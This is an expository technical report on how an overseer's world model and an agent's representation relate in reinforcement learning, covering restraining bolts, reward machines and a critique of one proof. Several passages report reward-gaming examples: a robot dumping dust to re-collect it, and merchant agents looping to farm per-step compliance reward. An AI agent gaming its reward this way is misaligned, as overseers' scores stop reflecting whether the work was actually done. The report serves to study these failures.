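# The correspondence problem between an overseer's world model and an agent's representation

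## What an overseer and an agent each represent

Many AI systems learn from scores given by an overseer, which may be a person or a program. The system being scored, called the agent, changes its behaviour to earn better scores. The overseer has a picture of the world in which its scores make sense. The agent has its own picture, which it uses to perceive, predict and plan, and the two need not contain the same things. Researchers call the things and properties in such a picture its ontology, and a picture that supports prediction a world model. The correspondence problem is the question of how the contents of the two pictures relate, and how loose that relation can become before the agent can no longer learn from the scores what the overseer means by them.

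*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party. The robot registers its own position and the locations of the drinks, snacks and people, but it cannot tell guests apart and has no information about their ages. Its supervisor, a separate program, tracks who each guest is, how old they are and what they have already received, but does not use positions. It uses the guest information partly to keep alcohol away from minors.

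Such a gap can have causes other than cheap sensors, and sometimes the overseer sees less than the agent. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) pairs a non-technical chief executive with an AI coding agent that proposes to rewrite the company's login code. The agent reads the codebase and finds a hidden timing bug that the rewrite will expose under heavy traffic. The executive cannot inspect code and sees only login failures and user complaints. However, she knows how much she values reliability over speed, which the agent does not.

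### Two descriptions of one world

De Giacomo and colleagues supply a notation that fits both pairs. W is the set of possible world states, and w is one of them. A feature is a function that takes a world state and returns a value, such as a number, a colour, or a yes or no. The agent's features, s = f(w), are everything its representation records about w. The overseer's features, l = g(w), are everything the overseer's representation records about the same w. The reward r(l) depends on l, and sometimes on a sequence of l's. Because s and l both come from w, they are, in the paper's phrase, "correlated by the world itself", even if nobody writes the correlation down.

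Writing it down would mean giving a translation, which is a function t with t(s) = l in every world state. Such a function may or may not exist, and four states of the party are enough to see why. The table leaves out what each guest has received, since that doesn't affect the point.

| World state w | Agent's features s = f(w) | Overseer's features l = g(w) |
|---|---|---|
| w₁: a 34-year-old sits at the window table | guest at the window table | adult |
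| w₂: a 15-year-old sits at the window table | guest at the window table | minor |
| w₃: a 22-year-old sits at the door table | guest at the door table | adult |
| w₄: a 61-year-old sits at the door table | guest at the door table | adult |

The robot cannot distinguish w₃ from w₄, and this does no harm, because the supervisor puts both under "adult". It cannot distinguish w₁ from w₂ either, and there the supervisor's features differ. A translation would have to return "adult" and "minor" for the same input, which no function can do. So a translation from s to l exists exactly when world states that the agent cannot tell apart never differ in l:

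f(w) = f(w′) implies g(w) = g(w′), for all w and w′ in W.

If the condition holds, the translation maps each s to the one value of l that all its world states share. The condition doesn't guarantee the reverse translation, which also fails in this table. "Adult" covers guests at both tables, so nobody could work out from l where a guest is sitting.

The same condition appears elsewhere under other names. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) calls one representation "finer" than another when states that are equal under the first are always equal under the second. Philosophers call the condition supervenience, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) illustrates with a forger who copies an El Greco molecule for molecule. The copy must share the original's shape, weight and arrangement of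 colours, but it need not share its authorship or price. An agent that represented only physical facts about the canvas could therefore recover the colours but not the authorship, however detailed those facts were.

Supervenience requires that l cannot differ without a difference in s, which is stronger than saying that it happens not to. Suppose the host seats children by the window and adults by the door, so that w₁ never occurs. Over the remaining three states, a translation does exist, with "window" meaning minor and "door" meaning adult. It is correct for that party, even though age has no deeper connection to where people sit. We therefore have to specify which states a translation must cover before we can ask whether one exists.

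The existence of a translation is also a fairly weak requirement. A robot that stores every raw camera frame discards nothing, so if the frames contain what the person cares about, a translation exists, but it may be hard to find. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, point out that learning from raw observations would take a huge and varied supply of human data, and their measure of alignment accounts for this difficulty. In the present notation, they look for a matrix F that minimizes the sum of ‖Fs − l‖² over the world states, and they add a penalty for every dimension of s. A representation scores well if it has few dimensions and a simple linear map recovers the human's features from it. In one experiment they review, features that people had taught a robot one at a time gave only a third of the error that raw observations gave, but this advantage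 disappeared when the taught features were noisy.

### How an agent learns from scores

The standard model of an agent that acts and collects rewards is the Markov decision process. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, and, for each action in each state, a reward and the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action.

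A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, either an action or a probability for each action. In reinforcement learning, an agent searches for a policy with high total reward without knowing the transition probabilities or the reward function, so it has to learn by acting. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, usually makes later rewards count for less.

Under partial observability, the agent receives an observation that depends on the state, but not the state itself. It can keep a probability for each possible state and update these as it acts and observes. These probabilities are its belief state. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a corridor of four squares, with a goal on the third and the other three identical in appearance. The agent is equally likely to be on any of the three identical squares, and it tries to move east. The move works nine times in ten and otherwise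 takes it west. If the agent does not see the goal, the probabilities for squares one, two and four become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second step east without seeing the goal, they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The agent's view has not changed, but it now has a good idea of where it is because it remembers what it did.

Memory therefore belongs in s, and it can make a translation possible when the current view alone does not. Vereecken and colleagues give an example in which merging two states makes the reward for an action either 0 or 1, depending on the previous action. An agent cannot predict the reward from the merged state alone, but it can do so perfectly if it remembers its previous action.

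Textbook notation tends to hide the difference between the world's state and the agent's internal state. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives them separate letters, then describes the common simplification in which the observation reveals everything and one letter serves for both. Then s = w, the translation is just g, and the correspondence problem reduces to learning g. Real agents' observations rarely reveal everything. In Murphy's example, an image of a door may match many places in a building, each of which requires a different action.

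In most current systems, nobody writes f by hand. A latent variable is a quantity in a model that nobody observes directly; *Training Latent Variable Models with Auto-encoding Variational Bayes* (2022) notes that such variables can often represent hidden causes of observations. An encoder is the part of a neural network that turns an observation into values for the latent variables, and a decoder does the reverse, as *How Generative Models Generate* (2026) explains for one common design. The encoder computes much of f, so training determines which distinctions s preserves.

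That training may have been unrelated to the overseer's reward. In *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, Kim (2026) states as a proposition that a latent state can keep everything needed to predict future observations and still drop distinctions that affect reward. For example, a party robot could learn to predict very well where guests will walk without distinguishing the 34-year-old from the 15-year-old.

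Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system met in training and those it meets later. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) writes it as p_train ≠ p_test, where p is the probability of each kind of example. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that trained on daytime images and then has to work at night, when brightness and contrast are different.

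### Learnability, generalisation and fidelity

"Does the reward still work when the overseer and the agent represent the world differently?" combines at least three questions, and a set-up can pass on two of them and fail on the other. This report separates the questions so that it can compare ten rather different cases on the same terms, though the division is not standard in the literature.

Learnability is whether the agent can learn to score well from what it can see. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) gives an example in which only learnability fails. A teacher knows which of several doors hides the prize and opens it at once. The student trains to copy the teacher without seeing what the teacher knows, so it learns an average of the teacher's choices, which can amount to picking at random. The score is correct, since it rewards opening the door with the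 prize. Generalisation also holds, but only in the sense that the student's poor score is no worse on new doors than on old ones.

*RAIL* (2026) directly tested whether students fell short of their teachers because they learned badly or because they lacked the teacher's information. It reran four training methods that had left students well short of their teachers, this time giving the students information that matched the teacher's. All four methods now brought the students level with their teachers or close to it, in all four environments. In one environment, the students caught up even though they received camera images while the teacher kept its direct readout of the state. This fits the condition in the table that the agent's features must preserve the distinctions that matter, even if they don't look like the overseer's.

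An agent can sometimes learn a distinction it is missing by gathering more information. In a puzzle from *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024), one of two doors hides a tiger and the other hides treasure, and the agent may listen before opening either. The expert already knows which door is which, so it never listens. A naive imitator never listens either, treats the expert's choices as random, and averages a return of −45 before discounting. An agent that learned from the payoffs would have a reason to listen first. Whether an agent can learn a distinction therefore depends on the kind of signal the overseer sends, the actions open to the agent, and the agent's sensors.

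Generalisation is whether the agent still scores well in situations unlike those in training. At the party where all the children sit by the window, the robot learns to bring juice to the window and beer to the door, and earns full marks. The marks are accurate because no minor gets alcohol. At the next party the host abandons the seating plan, and the robot pours beer for a teenager by the door. The supervisor correctly marks it down, so the score is still accurate. The robot failed because it relied on a translation that was valid only on the training states. Bobu and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which a network relies on features that look causal in training but fail under distribution shift.

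Fidelity holds when a high score means that the world is as the overseer intended. In a stock example that Bobu and colleagues repeat, a robot rewarded for the amount of dust it collects does best by dumping its dust on the floor and sweeping it up again. Learnability and generalisation both hold, because the robot can see the dust and the trick works in any house. Fidelity fails because the overseer's own features, l, record dust collected but not dust dumped, so a high score does not mean the floor is clean. The chief executive runs the same risk if she scores the coding agent by complaints in a week of light traffic, when the timing bug does not show up. Better perception by the agent would not help, since even a perfect translation from s to l would only let it pursue more accurately an l that leaves out something the overseer cares about.

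### Three ways to connect reward and representation

In the loosest coupling, the overseer computes the reward r(l) from its own features and sends the agent the number, perhaps with a few extra signals. No one writes down a translation between the two representations, which are connected only through the world. De Giacomo and colleagues argue that this can be enough for learning. They also note that formally checking whether the finished policy obeys the rule requires modeling how the agent's actions change l, which means linking s to l.

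The alternative is to attempt the translation, or at least to measure whether one exists. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) shows how a machine that infers a person's values from behaviour can go wrong without it. Alice prefers the bakery to the fast-food place, but the only way to the bakery runs through a building that she doesn't realise is unlocked, so she buys her coffee at the fast-food place. An observer that knows the building is unlocked, and assumes Alice knows it too, concludes that she prefers the fast-food place.

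The paper shows that the policy such an observer learns and the policy of one that models Alice's own picture of the city can differ in value on the true task by up to γ/(1 − γ)² times the largest reward times the mismatch between her picture and the real layout. The factor γ/(1 − γ)² is 90 at γ = 0.9 and 9,900 at γ = 0.99. In simulated mazes built on the same idea, a program that inferred only rewards confidently picked the wrong goal as the walker's favourite. A program that inferred rewards and concepts together picked the right one, although the walker had reached it in just one maze out of three.

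A third approach is to state the goal in a world model separate from both the agent's internals and the overseer's ongoing judgement, and to check the agent's proposed actions against that model. The agent can then represent the world in any terms, but the separate model must match the world in the respects that the goal mentions.

The first four of the ten cases leave the reward outside, starting with the party robot and the full rule its supervisor imposes. The next five concern translation and include ontology identification, the problem of finding what a goal refers to after the agent's model of the world has changed. The last case puts the goal in a separate model.

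## Restraining bolts: rewards over features the agent cannot see

De Giacomo and colleagues call the party robot's supervisor a restraining bolt, after the *Star Wars* device that lets owners limit what a droid can do. The robot already earns a reward for each delivery, and without a bolt it learns to take one item to any guest by the shortest path. The bolt adds a rule that the robot must serve every guest exactly one drink and one snack, and give no alcohol to minors. Whoever writes the rule works only with the bolt's features l and does not need to know the robot's features s, but does need to know the rough size of the robot's existing rewards to scale the new ones suitably.

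Whether a delivery obeys this rule depends on what happened earlier in the evening, so the rule must describe sequences of events. De Giacomo and colleagues write it in a temporal logic called LTLf, which adds "next" and "until" to the usual "and", "or" and "not", and can use them to define "eventually" and "always". The ban on alcohol for minors, for example, becomes □(alcohol → ¬minor), where □ means "always", → means "if ... then" and ¬ means "not". The f stands for "finite", because the formulas describe sequences that end. The paper also allows LDLf, a more expressive logic that can describe repeating patterns.

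### What the bolt sends to the agent

A known procedure converts each formula into a finite automaton, a fixed list of states with instructions for moving between them. The automaton reads one l per time step and is in an accepting state exactly when the sequence so far satisfies the formula. For a party with one guest, the rule's automaton has five states: nothing served, drink served, snack served, both served, and rule broken. With two guests, it has 17 states, one for each of the 4 × 4 combinations of progress and one for a broken rule.

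At each training step, the robot acts and the world moves to a new state w. The robot's sensors turn w into s, and the bolt's sensors turn it into l. The bolt uses l to move the automaton from its old state q to a new state q′. The robot receives q′ from the bolt, along with an extra reward if q′ is accepting, but it never receives l.

The reward alone would not be enough. Suppose the robot is at a guest's table with a packet of biscuits. Handing them over completes the order if the guest has had a drink but no snack, but breaks the rule if the guest has already had a snack. The robot's s is identical in both situations because s does not record who received what. The reward therefore depends on history, so the process is not Markov and standard learning algorithms do not apply. Adding q to the state fixes this for the history that the rule depends on. Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi showed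 in 2018 that a process with such rewards becomes an ordinary Markov decision process once the automaton's state is part of the agent's state.

De Giacomo and colleagues consider it virtually impossible for a designer to invent such progress markers by hand, except for very simple rules. The number of automaton states can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

The automaton state q is a very selective summary of l. Before anyone has received a drink, q is the same whether the guests are all adults or all children, because the rule has not yet depended on their ages. De Giacomo and colleagues consider it an advantage that q does not reveal l. For the same reason, q helps with what the robot has forgotten but generally not with features it cannot see.

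### Theorem 6 and the experiments

The paper's main result, Theorem 6, concerns an agent whose state is the pair (q, s), where q holds the current state of each rule's automaton. Its reward for a step is

R(q, s, a, q′, s′) = R_ag(s, a, s′) + the sum of rᵢ over every rule i whose automaton is in an accepting state in q′.

Here R_ag is the agent's original reward, a is its action and rᵢ is the reward attached to rule i. According to the theorem, learning with a bolt reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning on these pairs, and an optimal policy for the pairs is optimal for the original problem. This is a strong claim because the original problem allows policies that use the entire history of q and s. If the theorem is right, the agent does not need that history, and nobody has to write down how s relates to l.

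De Giacomo and colleagues tested the method in simulation on three tasks. In Breakout, a video game in which a ball knocks out bricks, the bolt requires the agent to clear the columns from left to right. In Sapientino, a children's game, a small robot moves over a grid of 5 × 7 cells and beeps to announce a visit. The grid has seven colours with three cells each, and the bolt requires the robot to visit either two or three cells of every colour, with the colours in a set order. The third task is a cocktail party with two guests.

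| Task | Agent's features | Bolt's features | Time limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, 4 × 6 bricks, agent moves and fires | paddle position; ball position and direction | which bricks remain | 5 minutes | learned the column order |
| Breakout, 4 × 5 bricks, agent only moves | same | same | 1 hour | learned the column order |
| Sapientino, two cells per colour, robot moves in any direction | position and heading | colour of the cell; whether the robot just beeped | 3 minutes | score 14 |
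| Sapientino, three cells per colour, robot has to turn | same | same | 1 hour | score 21 |
| Cocktail party, two guests | robot's position; locations of people and items | identity, age and received items | 3 minutes | score 4 |

The Sapientino scores equal the number of visits the rules require, which is 14 for two cells of each of the seven colours and 21 for three. The party score of 4 means that each guest received one drink and one snack, which the robot achieved after about a minute of simulation. All the tasks used n-step Sarsa, with a discount factor of 0.999 and a random action 20% of the time. The bolt also gave part of the reward early, as the automaton moved towards acceptance, so that the agent could start learning before it found a complete solution.

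De Giacomo and colleagues chose each time limit so that the agent would always find a policy that obeyed the rule. The experiments are therefore good evidence that such policies can be learned, but little evidence of how often learning fails when nobody has tuned the limit. *Restraining bolts for Reinforcement Learning agents*, a follow-up by De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2020), adds a grid world modelled on Minecraft, where agents learned ten tasks of collecting resources and using tools, again from position and heading plus the automaton state. Training took 5 minutes for the robot that could move in any direction and 15 minutes for the one that had to turn.

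De Giacomo and colleagues prove only that the agent will conform to the bolt's rules "as much as possible". The agent is free to break a rule during training, and it may still break it afterwards, because the rule can use any features and any formula and so may require something the agent can't do.

### A gap in the proof

How much is possible depends on what the agent can see, and the proof of Theorem 6 passes over this. The proof concerns v(q, s, l), the total discounted reward that follows, on average, from a situation with those values. De Giacomo and colleagues set out to show that v does not depend on l, so that an agent loses nothing by treating (q, s) as the whole state. They express v through the probability of each next situation given the present one, P(q′, s′, l′ | q, s, l, a). Then they observe that q′ can be computed from q and l′, without l, and conclude that

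P(q′, s′, l′ | q, s, l, a) = P(q′, s′, l′ | q, s, a).

With l gone from the right-hand side, the rest of the proof is routine.

The observation is correct, but the equation doesn't follow from it. (This objection is this report's reading of the proof and does not come from the literature on bolts.) The left-hand side equals P(s′, l′ | s, l, a) when q′ is the state the automaton reaches from q on reading l′, and zero otherwise. The observation shows that the condition on q′ doesn't depend on l, but P(s′, l′ | s, l, a) still does, because hidden facts persist. For example, a guest who is fifteen before the drink arrives is still fifteen afterwards. The paper's model allows for this, since it makes the next s and l depend on the current s, l and action.

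Suppose a robot must serve beer to adults and juice to minors. One guest comes to the table, and the robot pours one drink, earning 1 for the right drink and 0 for the wrong one. Minors make up 30% of guests, and the robot cannot see age. Until it pours, q and s are the same for every guest.

If the robot pours beer, the automaton moves to its accepting state with probability 1 for an adult and 0 for a minor. The disputed equation requires these two probabilities to be equal. The value of the situation under the policy "always pour beer" is also 1 or 0, depending on l, and averages 0.7. No blind policy does better, since juice for everyone earns 0.3 and any mixture falls in between. A robot that could see age would earn 1.0.

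The best blind policy gives beer to every minor, even though the bolt scores every drink correctly. Changing the rewards can only change which mistake the robot makes. If the penalty for giving beer to a minor were more than 4/3 points, giving everyone juice would become the better policy, and every adult would get the wrong drink. No choice of rewards makes the robot serve both groups correctly, so this is a failure of learnability as defined in the first section.

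The example refutes a step in the proof but not the theorem. The theorem compares only policies that depend on q and s, and none of these can earn more than 0.7 in the example, with or without memory. A slightly longer version of the example refutes the theorem too. Suppose each guest hangs up a coat before sitting down, adults on a high hook and minors on a low one. The robot sees which hook the guest uses, but once the guest is at the table, its view is the same as in the first example. The automaton's state has not changed either, because nobody has been served. A policy that remembers the hook earns 1.0, while one that uses only the current (q, s) earns 0.7. The original problem allows policies with memory, so the best policy for the pairs is not optimal for the original problem.

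Memory would solve the problem in the coat-hook party example, just as it helps the agent in Kaelbling and colleagues' corridor, but it cannot help when the robot never had a clue to remember.

Theorem 6 is correct under an extra condition. For every pair (q, s) that can occur, all the values of l compatible with it must give the same probabilities for the next q′ and s′, whatever the agent does. Then the pairs form a Markov decision process, and the agent can ignore l. The condition holds if there is a translation from (q, s) to l, because each pair is then compatible with only one l. It can also hold without a translation, for instance if l records something that affects neither the automaton nor anything the agent will ever see.

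### Did the experiments meet the condition?

In Sapientino, the robot cannot see colours. But as long as the coloured cells stay where they are, its position determines the colour of the cell underneath it, and its own action determines whether it just beeped. Trial and error is therefore enough for it to learn which positions the bolt rewards at each stage.

The cocktail party example is less clear. De Giacomo and colleagues place the guests at tables in "predefined known positions". If each guest always has the same seat, position determines age and identity, q supplies what each guest has received, and there is no problem. The robot would have learned that guests at one table may be served beer, much as the robot in the first section learned the host's seating plan, and it would fail in the same way when the guests swapped places.

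Fixed seats may not even be necessary, because the party rule forbids alcohol for minors without requiring it for adults. *Preemptive Restraining Bolts* (Varricchione, Alechina, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2023) describes the drinks in this scenario as coke and beer. A robot can therefore score 4 without any information about age by taking coke and biscuits to one table and then to the other, using q to track which delivery comes next. The beer-and-juice rule prevents this solution because each drink is wrong for somebody. The party result is convincing evidence that the automaton state lets a robot without memory follow a rule about history, but it doesn't test whether the robot can follow a rule about a property of its guests that it cannot see.

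The theorem requires this condition, but an agent can sometimes learn a good policy without it. In Breakout, learning succeeded even though the task seems to violate the condition. The ball bounces off a brick only if the brick is still there, but the agent's features do not include the bricks, and the rule only requires the automaton to track columns. So what the agent sees next depends on hidden features. The learning algorithm probably helped. It was set to add up as many as 100 steps of actual reward before relying on its estimate for a pair (q, s), which makes it less sensitive to information missing from the pair. The missing information may also matter little for this task, since an agent that knows which column to attack can keep attacking it until q changes.

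### Later bolts

De Giacomo and colleagues restated the theorem in 2020 and referred readers to the 2019 proof. They stated that their method finds only policies without memory, and cited the theorem to argue that this restriction does not prevent an optimal solution. The coat-hook party is also a counterexample to that claim.

In the same year the group extended bolts to imitation. In *Imitation Learning over Heterogeneous Agents with Restraining Bolts*, De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues (2020) derive a logical formula from an expert's behaviour and attach a bolt containing it to a learner. The expert, learner and bolt can all describe the world differently, and nobody specifies a mapping between their descriptions. For the experiments, described on WhiteMech's *Transfer Learning over Heterogeneous Agents with Restraining Bolts* page, the researchers recorded play in a simplified version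 of each game. They kept only the bolt's features from each recording and labelled the recording good or bad according to a fixed formula. Deriving the formula from an expert spares the overseer the work of writing the rule, but it does not help a learner that cannot see a distinction in the formula.

Other researchers have changed the set-up in ways that avoid the faulty step, though not for that reason. Varricchione and colleagues wanted the guarantee that ordinary bolts lack. Their preemptive bolt attaches a formula to each action and lets the agent choose that action only when the formula is true. It gives no reward. For serving food to a guest, the formula requires that the robot is holding food and that the guest has not been served food before. These formulas refer only to the past and present, so software can update them from the current features and a record of which parts were true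 one step earlier. The record grows only linearly with the length of the formulas. In the cocktail party, the agent trained this way could learn faster than one with an ordinary bolt.

In 2024, Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues proved in *Pure-Past Action Masking* that an agent restricted in this way can still learn an optimal policy among those that obey the formulas. Their proof does not need l to drop out, because it includes l in the state on which the policy depends. That state contains the truth value of every part of every formula, down to basic facts such as whether a given guest is a minor. The designer can still choose the two sets of features separately, but the agent now sees l when it acts.

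Even a mask that kept these values private would reveal a lot. At the beer-and-juice party, it would leave the robot only one permitted drink for each guest, so the robot would serve everyone correctly without having learned anything about age. This is a good way to keep alcohol from minors, but because the bolt in effect makes the decision, it has to be present, with working sensors, at every party.

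A group at TU Wien has adapted restraining bolts to social and legal norms, starting from a criticism of how the original bolts give rewards. An agent satisfies a conditional norm such as "if you are at a tree, do not extract wood" whenever it is somewhere else. A bolt that rewards compliance at each step therefore rewards the agent just for being away from trees. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) found that their agents got stuck in cycles to collect more of this reward.

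In one example, a travelling merchant earns 50 points for extracting a resource and 100 for each one unloaded at the market. The bolt gives a reward r for each step in which the merchant complies with the norm about trees. Obeying is better for the merchant than taking the wood only if r exceeds 50 + 100γ⁶, which is about 103.1 when the discount factor γ is 0.9. The merchant can also stay in a bandit area, making hopeless attempts to escape and collecting r each time, until the episode ends with a penalty of 50 points. Finishing the journey is better than this only if r is below about 60.0, so no value of r meets both conditions.

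This is a failure of fidelity, since the stalled merchant scores highly after abandoning its task, but Neufeld and colleagues' calculation makes it look somewhat worse than it is. In their calculation, the disobedient merchant loses r for only one step. An "always" formula stays false after one breach, so with the 2019 automaton the merchant would lose r for every remaining step as well. The lower limit on r then falls to about 22, and any r between 22 and 60 meets both conditions. De Giacomo and colleagues also provided a feature called Done, which becomes true at the end of an episode. A bolt could use it to give the reward once, at the end, so the merchant would gain nothing by waiting. The criticism is a fair warning about bolts that give a reward at every step.

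Neufeld and colleagues' remedy is to describe violations instead of compliance, and to punish each violation when it happens. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) treats each norm as a separate objective and uses an algorithm, instead of trial and error, to compute how large the punishments should be. The paper proves that, when the norms do not conflict, a policy that is optimal for every norm minimizes the discounted number of violations of each one. If norms conflict, the designer can rank them. *Built to Behave* (Tulcan, 2026) adds a bolt that treats norms as expressions of human values and permits a violation when those values justify it.

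These results give stronger guarantees than Theorem 6 but need a stronger assumption. Neufeld and colleagues redefine the bolt to include a labelling function, which translates each of the agent's states s into l, the set of facts that are true in it. Each s now has only one l, so the disputed equation is harmless. The function also rules out the party robot that cannot tell a minor from an adult. The agent does not have to know the function, but the function has to exist, and the 2025 paper requires the bolt and the agent's model to share it.

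The group's most recent extension, in which neural networks learn to play Pac-Man under norms, still relies on this assumption. The maze has 55 food pellets and two ghosts, which produce too many combinations for the tables of values that earlier normative bolts used. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) acknowledge that such a function would be a strong assumption in many real-world problems. They suggest supplying the labels by other means, such as a program that detects objects in images, though such a program can get some labels wrong.

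## Reward machines: when the agent misreads the terms of its reward

A restraining bolt sends its agent the automaton's state at every step, so the agent never has to judge whether an event in the rule has happened. Many other agents have to judge this themselves. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an autonomous car that loses reward for driving through a red light. Slush on the camera, glare from the sun or a truck in front can hide the light's colour. The car translates its own features into the overseer's, but sometimes gets the translation wrong.

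Researchers often write such rewards as a reward machine, which is a finite automaton that gives out rewards as it changes state. At each step, the machine reads which propositions from a list, such as "the light is red", are true. If the machine is in state u and σ is the set of true propositions, its next state is δᵤ(u, σ) and the reward is δᵣ(u, σ). A labelling function supplies σ by taking one step in the world (a state, an action and the next state) and returning the set of propositions that hold for that step. In the notation of the first section, σ is l, and the labelling function is a version of g that takes a step instead of a single state.

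### True rewards and uncertain labels

In *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) separate the labels that determine the reward from the labels the agent uses. During training, the true labelling function produces the reward, but the agent has no access to that function. It has an "abstraction model", which is any program that estimates relevant facts from the agent's history of observations and actions. The model can be a neural network, a sensor or a rule of thumb, and its estimates may be wrong. After training, the agent no longer sees rewards and must act on its history and these estimates.

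This problem is equivalent to one of partial observability with hidden state (w, u) (Theorem 4.1). The world moves from w to w′ as usual, and the machine moves from u to the state determined by the true labels. An optimal policy may therefore need the whole history. Theorem 6 on restraining bolts is wrong because it rules out this possibility.

According to Theorem 4.2, the choice of abstraction model does not affect optimal behaviour. The model computes its estimates from the agent's history, so they add no information to it, and an ideal learner could ignore a bad model and reconstruct a good one. In practice, the choice of model can still determine how fast an agent learns and whether it succeeds.

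Theorem 4.3 compares this agent with one that also sees the true labels after each action. Seeing the labels can improve the best policy only if part of the environment is hidden, because in a fully observable environment the labels are already a function of what the agent has seen. In Li and colleagues' proof, the world is in one of two states with equal probability and stays there. The agent's observation is the same in both, and each state has one action that earns a reward of 1. Over ten steps, an agent without labels can only guess and earns a total reward of 5 on average, while an agent with labels learns the state after its first guess and earns 9.5.

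The agent misreads its reward for a different reason in each case. In a fully observable environment, a correct translation exists but the agent has not learned it, whereas in a partly hidden one, such as the beer-and-juice party, there may be no correct translation to learn.

### Digging twice for the same gold

Li and colleagues illustrate the first case with a mining robot on a small grid. The robot earns 1 point for digging up gold and taking it to a depot, and loses 0.02 for each move. The four cells on the right contain gold, and two cells nearer the depot contain iron pyrite, which is worthless. The robot knows where it is but cannot reliably tell the two minerals apart. Its abstraction model gives each cell a fixed probability of containing gold. This probability is 0.6 for one of the pyrite cells and 0.3 for the other.

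Suppose the robot digs in the 0.6 cell. The probability that it now has gold should be 0.6, as far as it can tell. If it digs there again, the probability should still be 0.6, since either every dig in that cell produces gold or none does. But a robot that treats each dig as a separate chance will calculate the probability of at least one success in k digs, which is

1 − 0.4ᵏ.

This gives 0.84 after two digs and 0.936 after three. The robot has learned nothing new, and in fact it has only pyrite.

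The error also changes which plan looks best. If the model's errors about the two pyrite cells are unrelated, digging once in each should give a probability of 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.72, which is better than the 0.6 from staying put. But the mistaken calculation gives 0.84 for staying put, so the robot has a reason to dig in the same place again, and it also avoids having to move.

The underlying problem is that one model's errors are correlated across queries, and more queries help only to the extent that their errors differ. The model's estimate depends only on the cell, so a second query returns the same answer, including any mistake. A more realistic classifier would behave similarly if it misread an object from one angle and the camera stayed at that angle.

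### Three ways to track the machine

The robot must estimate u, the machine's state, and Li and colleagues compare three ways to do so. The naive method treats the model's most likely labels as true and updates u accordingly. A dig in the 0.6 cell then counts as gold, and the mistake carries over into every later estimate.

Independent updating keeps a probability for every machine state. At each step, it weights every combination of earlier state and possible labels by its probability and adds up the results. This method produced 0.84 and 0.936.

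The third method, temporal dependency modelling, estimates the machine's state directly from the whole history. In the mining task, the researchers used a hand-written rule that ignored repeated digs in the same cell. In the other tasks, they trained a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from step to step, on histories labelled with the true machine states.

Li and colleagues call a method consistent if it gives the correct probabilities when its abstraction model is ideal. All three methods are consistent in fully observable environments, but only direct estimation is consistent in general. Direct estimation is consistent almost by definition, since its ideal model already outputs the right answer, so the more informative result is that the other two methods can fail even with ideal models. Suppose a proposition is permanently true or permanently false, with equal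 probability, and the machine advances if it is true. After one uninformative observation, independent updating gives a probability of 0.5 that the machine has advanced. If the agent then sees clearly that the proposition was false all along, the probability should drop to zero. But independent updating can never go below 0.5, because the machine has no transition back to its earlier state.

The experiments used the mining task and three others. In Traffic Light, a car must fetch a package and return home through an intersection, and it cannot see the light when it reverses. In Kitchen, a robot must make sure three chores are done before it leaves the house, but it can't see which ones need doing until it enters the kitchen. In Colour Matching, a robot car must touch the pillar whose colour, one of 18 possible, matches a word, and then enter a portal. For each of these three tasks, the researchers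 trained the abstraction models on 2,000 episodes of random behaviour with true labels.

| Task | Naive | Independent updating | Direct estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold mining | digs in the 0.6 cell, then goes to the depot | digs repeatedly in the same places | digs in several different cells |
| Traffic Light | reverses through the intersection, even on red | waits for green | waits for green |
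| Kitchen | enters and does the chores | wanders about outside the kitchen | enters and does the chores |
| Colour Matching | learns an effective policy | learns an effective policy | learns an effective policy |

The Kitchen failure is the same error as in gold mining. Each chore has a 1/3 chance of being done from the start. Independent updating treats every step outside the kitchen as a new 1/3 chance that each chore is done, so after t steps its probability for each chore is 1 − (2/3)ᵗ. After ten steps, it gives a probability of about 95% that all three are done, when the correct figure is 1/27, or about 4%. The naive method does well here by luck. It rounds 1/3 down to "not done", which is often wrong but sends the robot into the kitchen to look. The same rounding is dangerous in Traffic Light, where the light is red less than half the time, so the naive estimate after the agent reverses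 through it is always "no violation".

Averaged over eight runs, direct estimation did about as well in every task as an agent with the true labels. A recurrent agent given no information about the reward machine made little progress in any task. This is good evidence that giving an agent the structure of its reward helps even when the agent misreads some of the terms. The results also show that Theorem 4.2 guarantees little in practice. The rewards in training were true, so the miner earned nothing for delivering pyrite, and its inputs included a record of where it had dug. A policy that avoided the pyrite was therefore available, but two of the three methods did not learn it.

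Direct estimation requires someone to supply true machine states for training. The trained network also works for only one reward machine, whereas a model that recognises red lights could be used in any task that involves them.

### Rewards from fallible labels

In 2024, Li and colleagues also found that OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled Traffic Light images nearly as well as a classifier trained for the task. Later work has tried to reduce the need for true labels further. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) learned the meaning of each proposition from a small set of labelled examples, then combined the propositions through reward machines.

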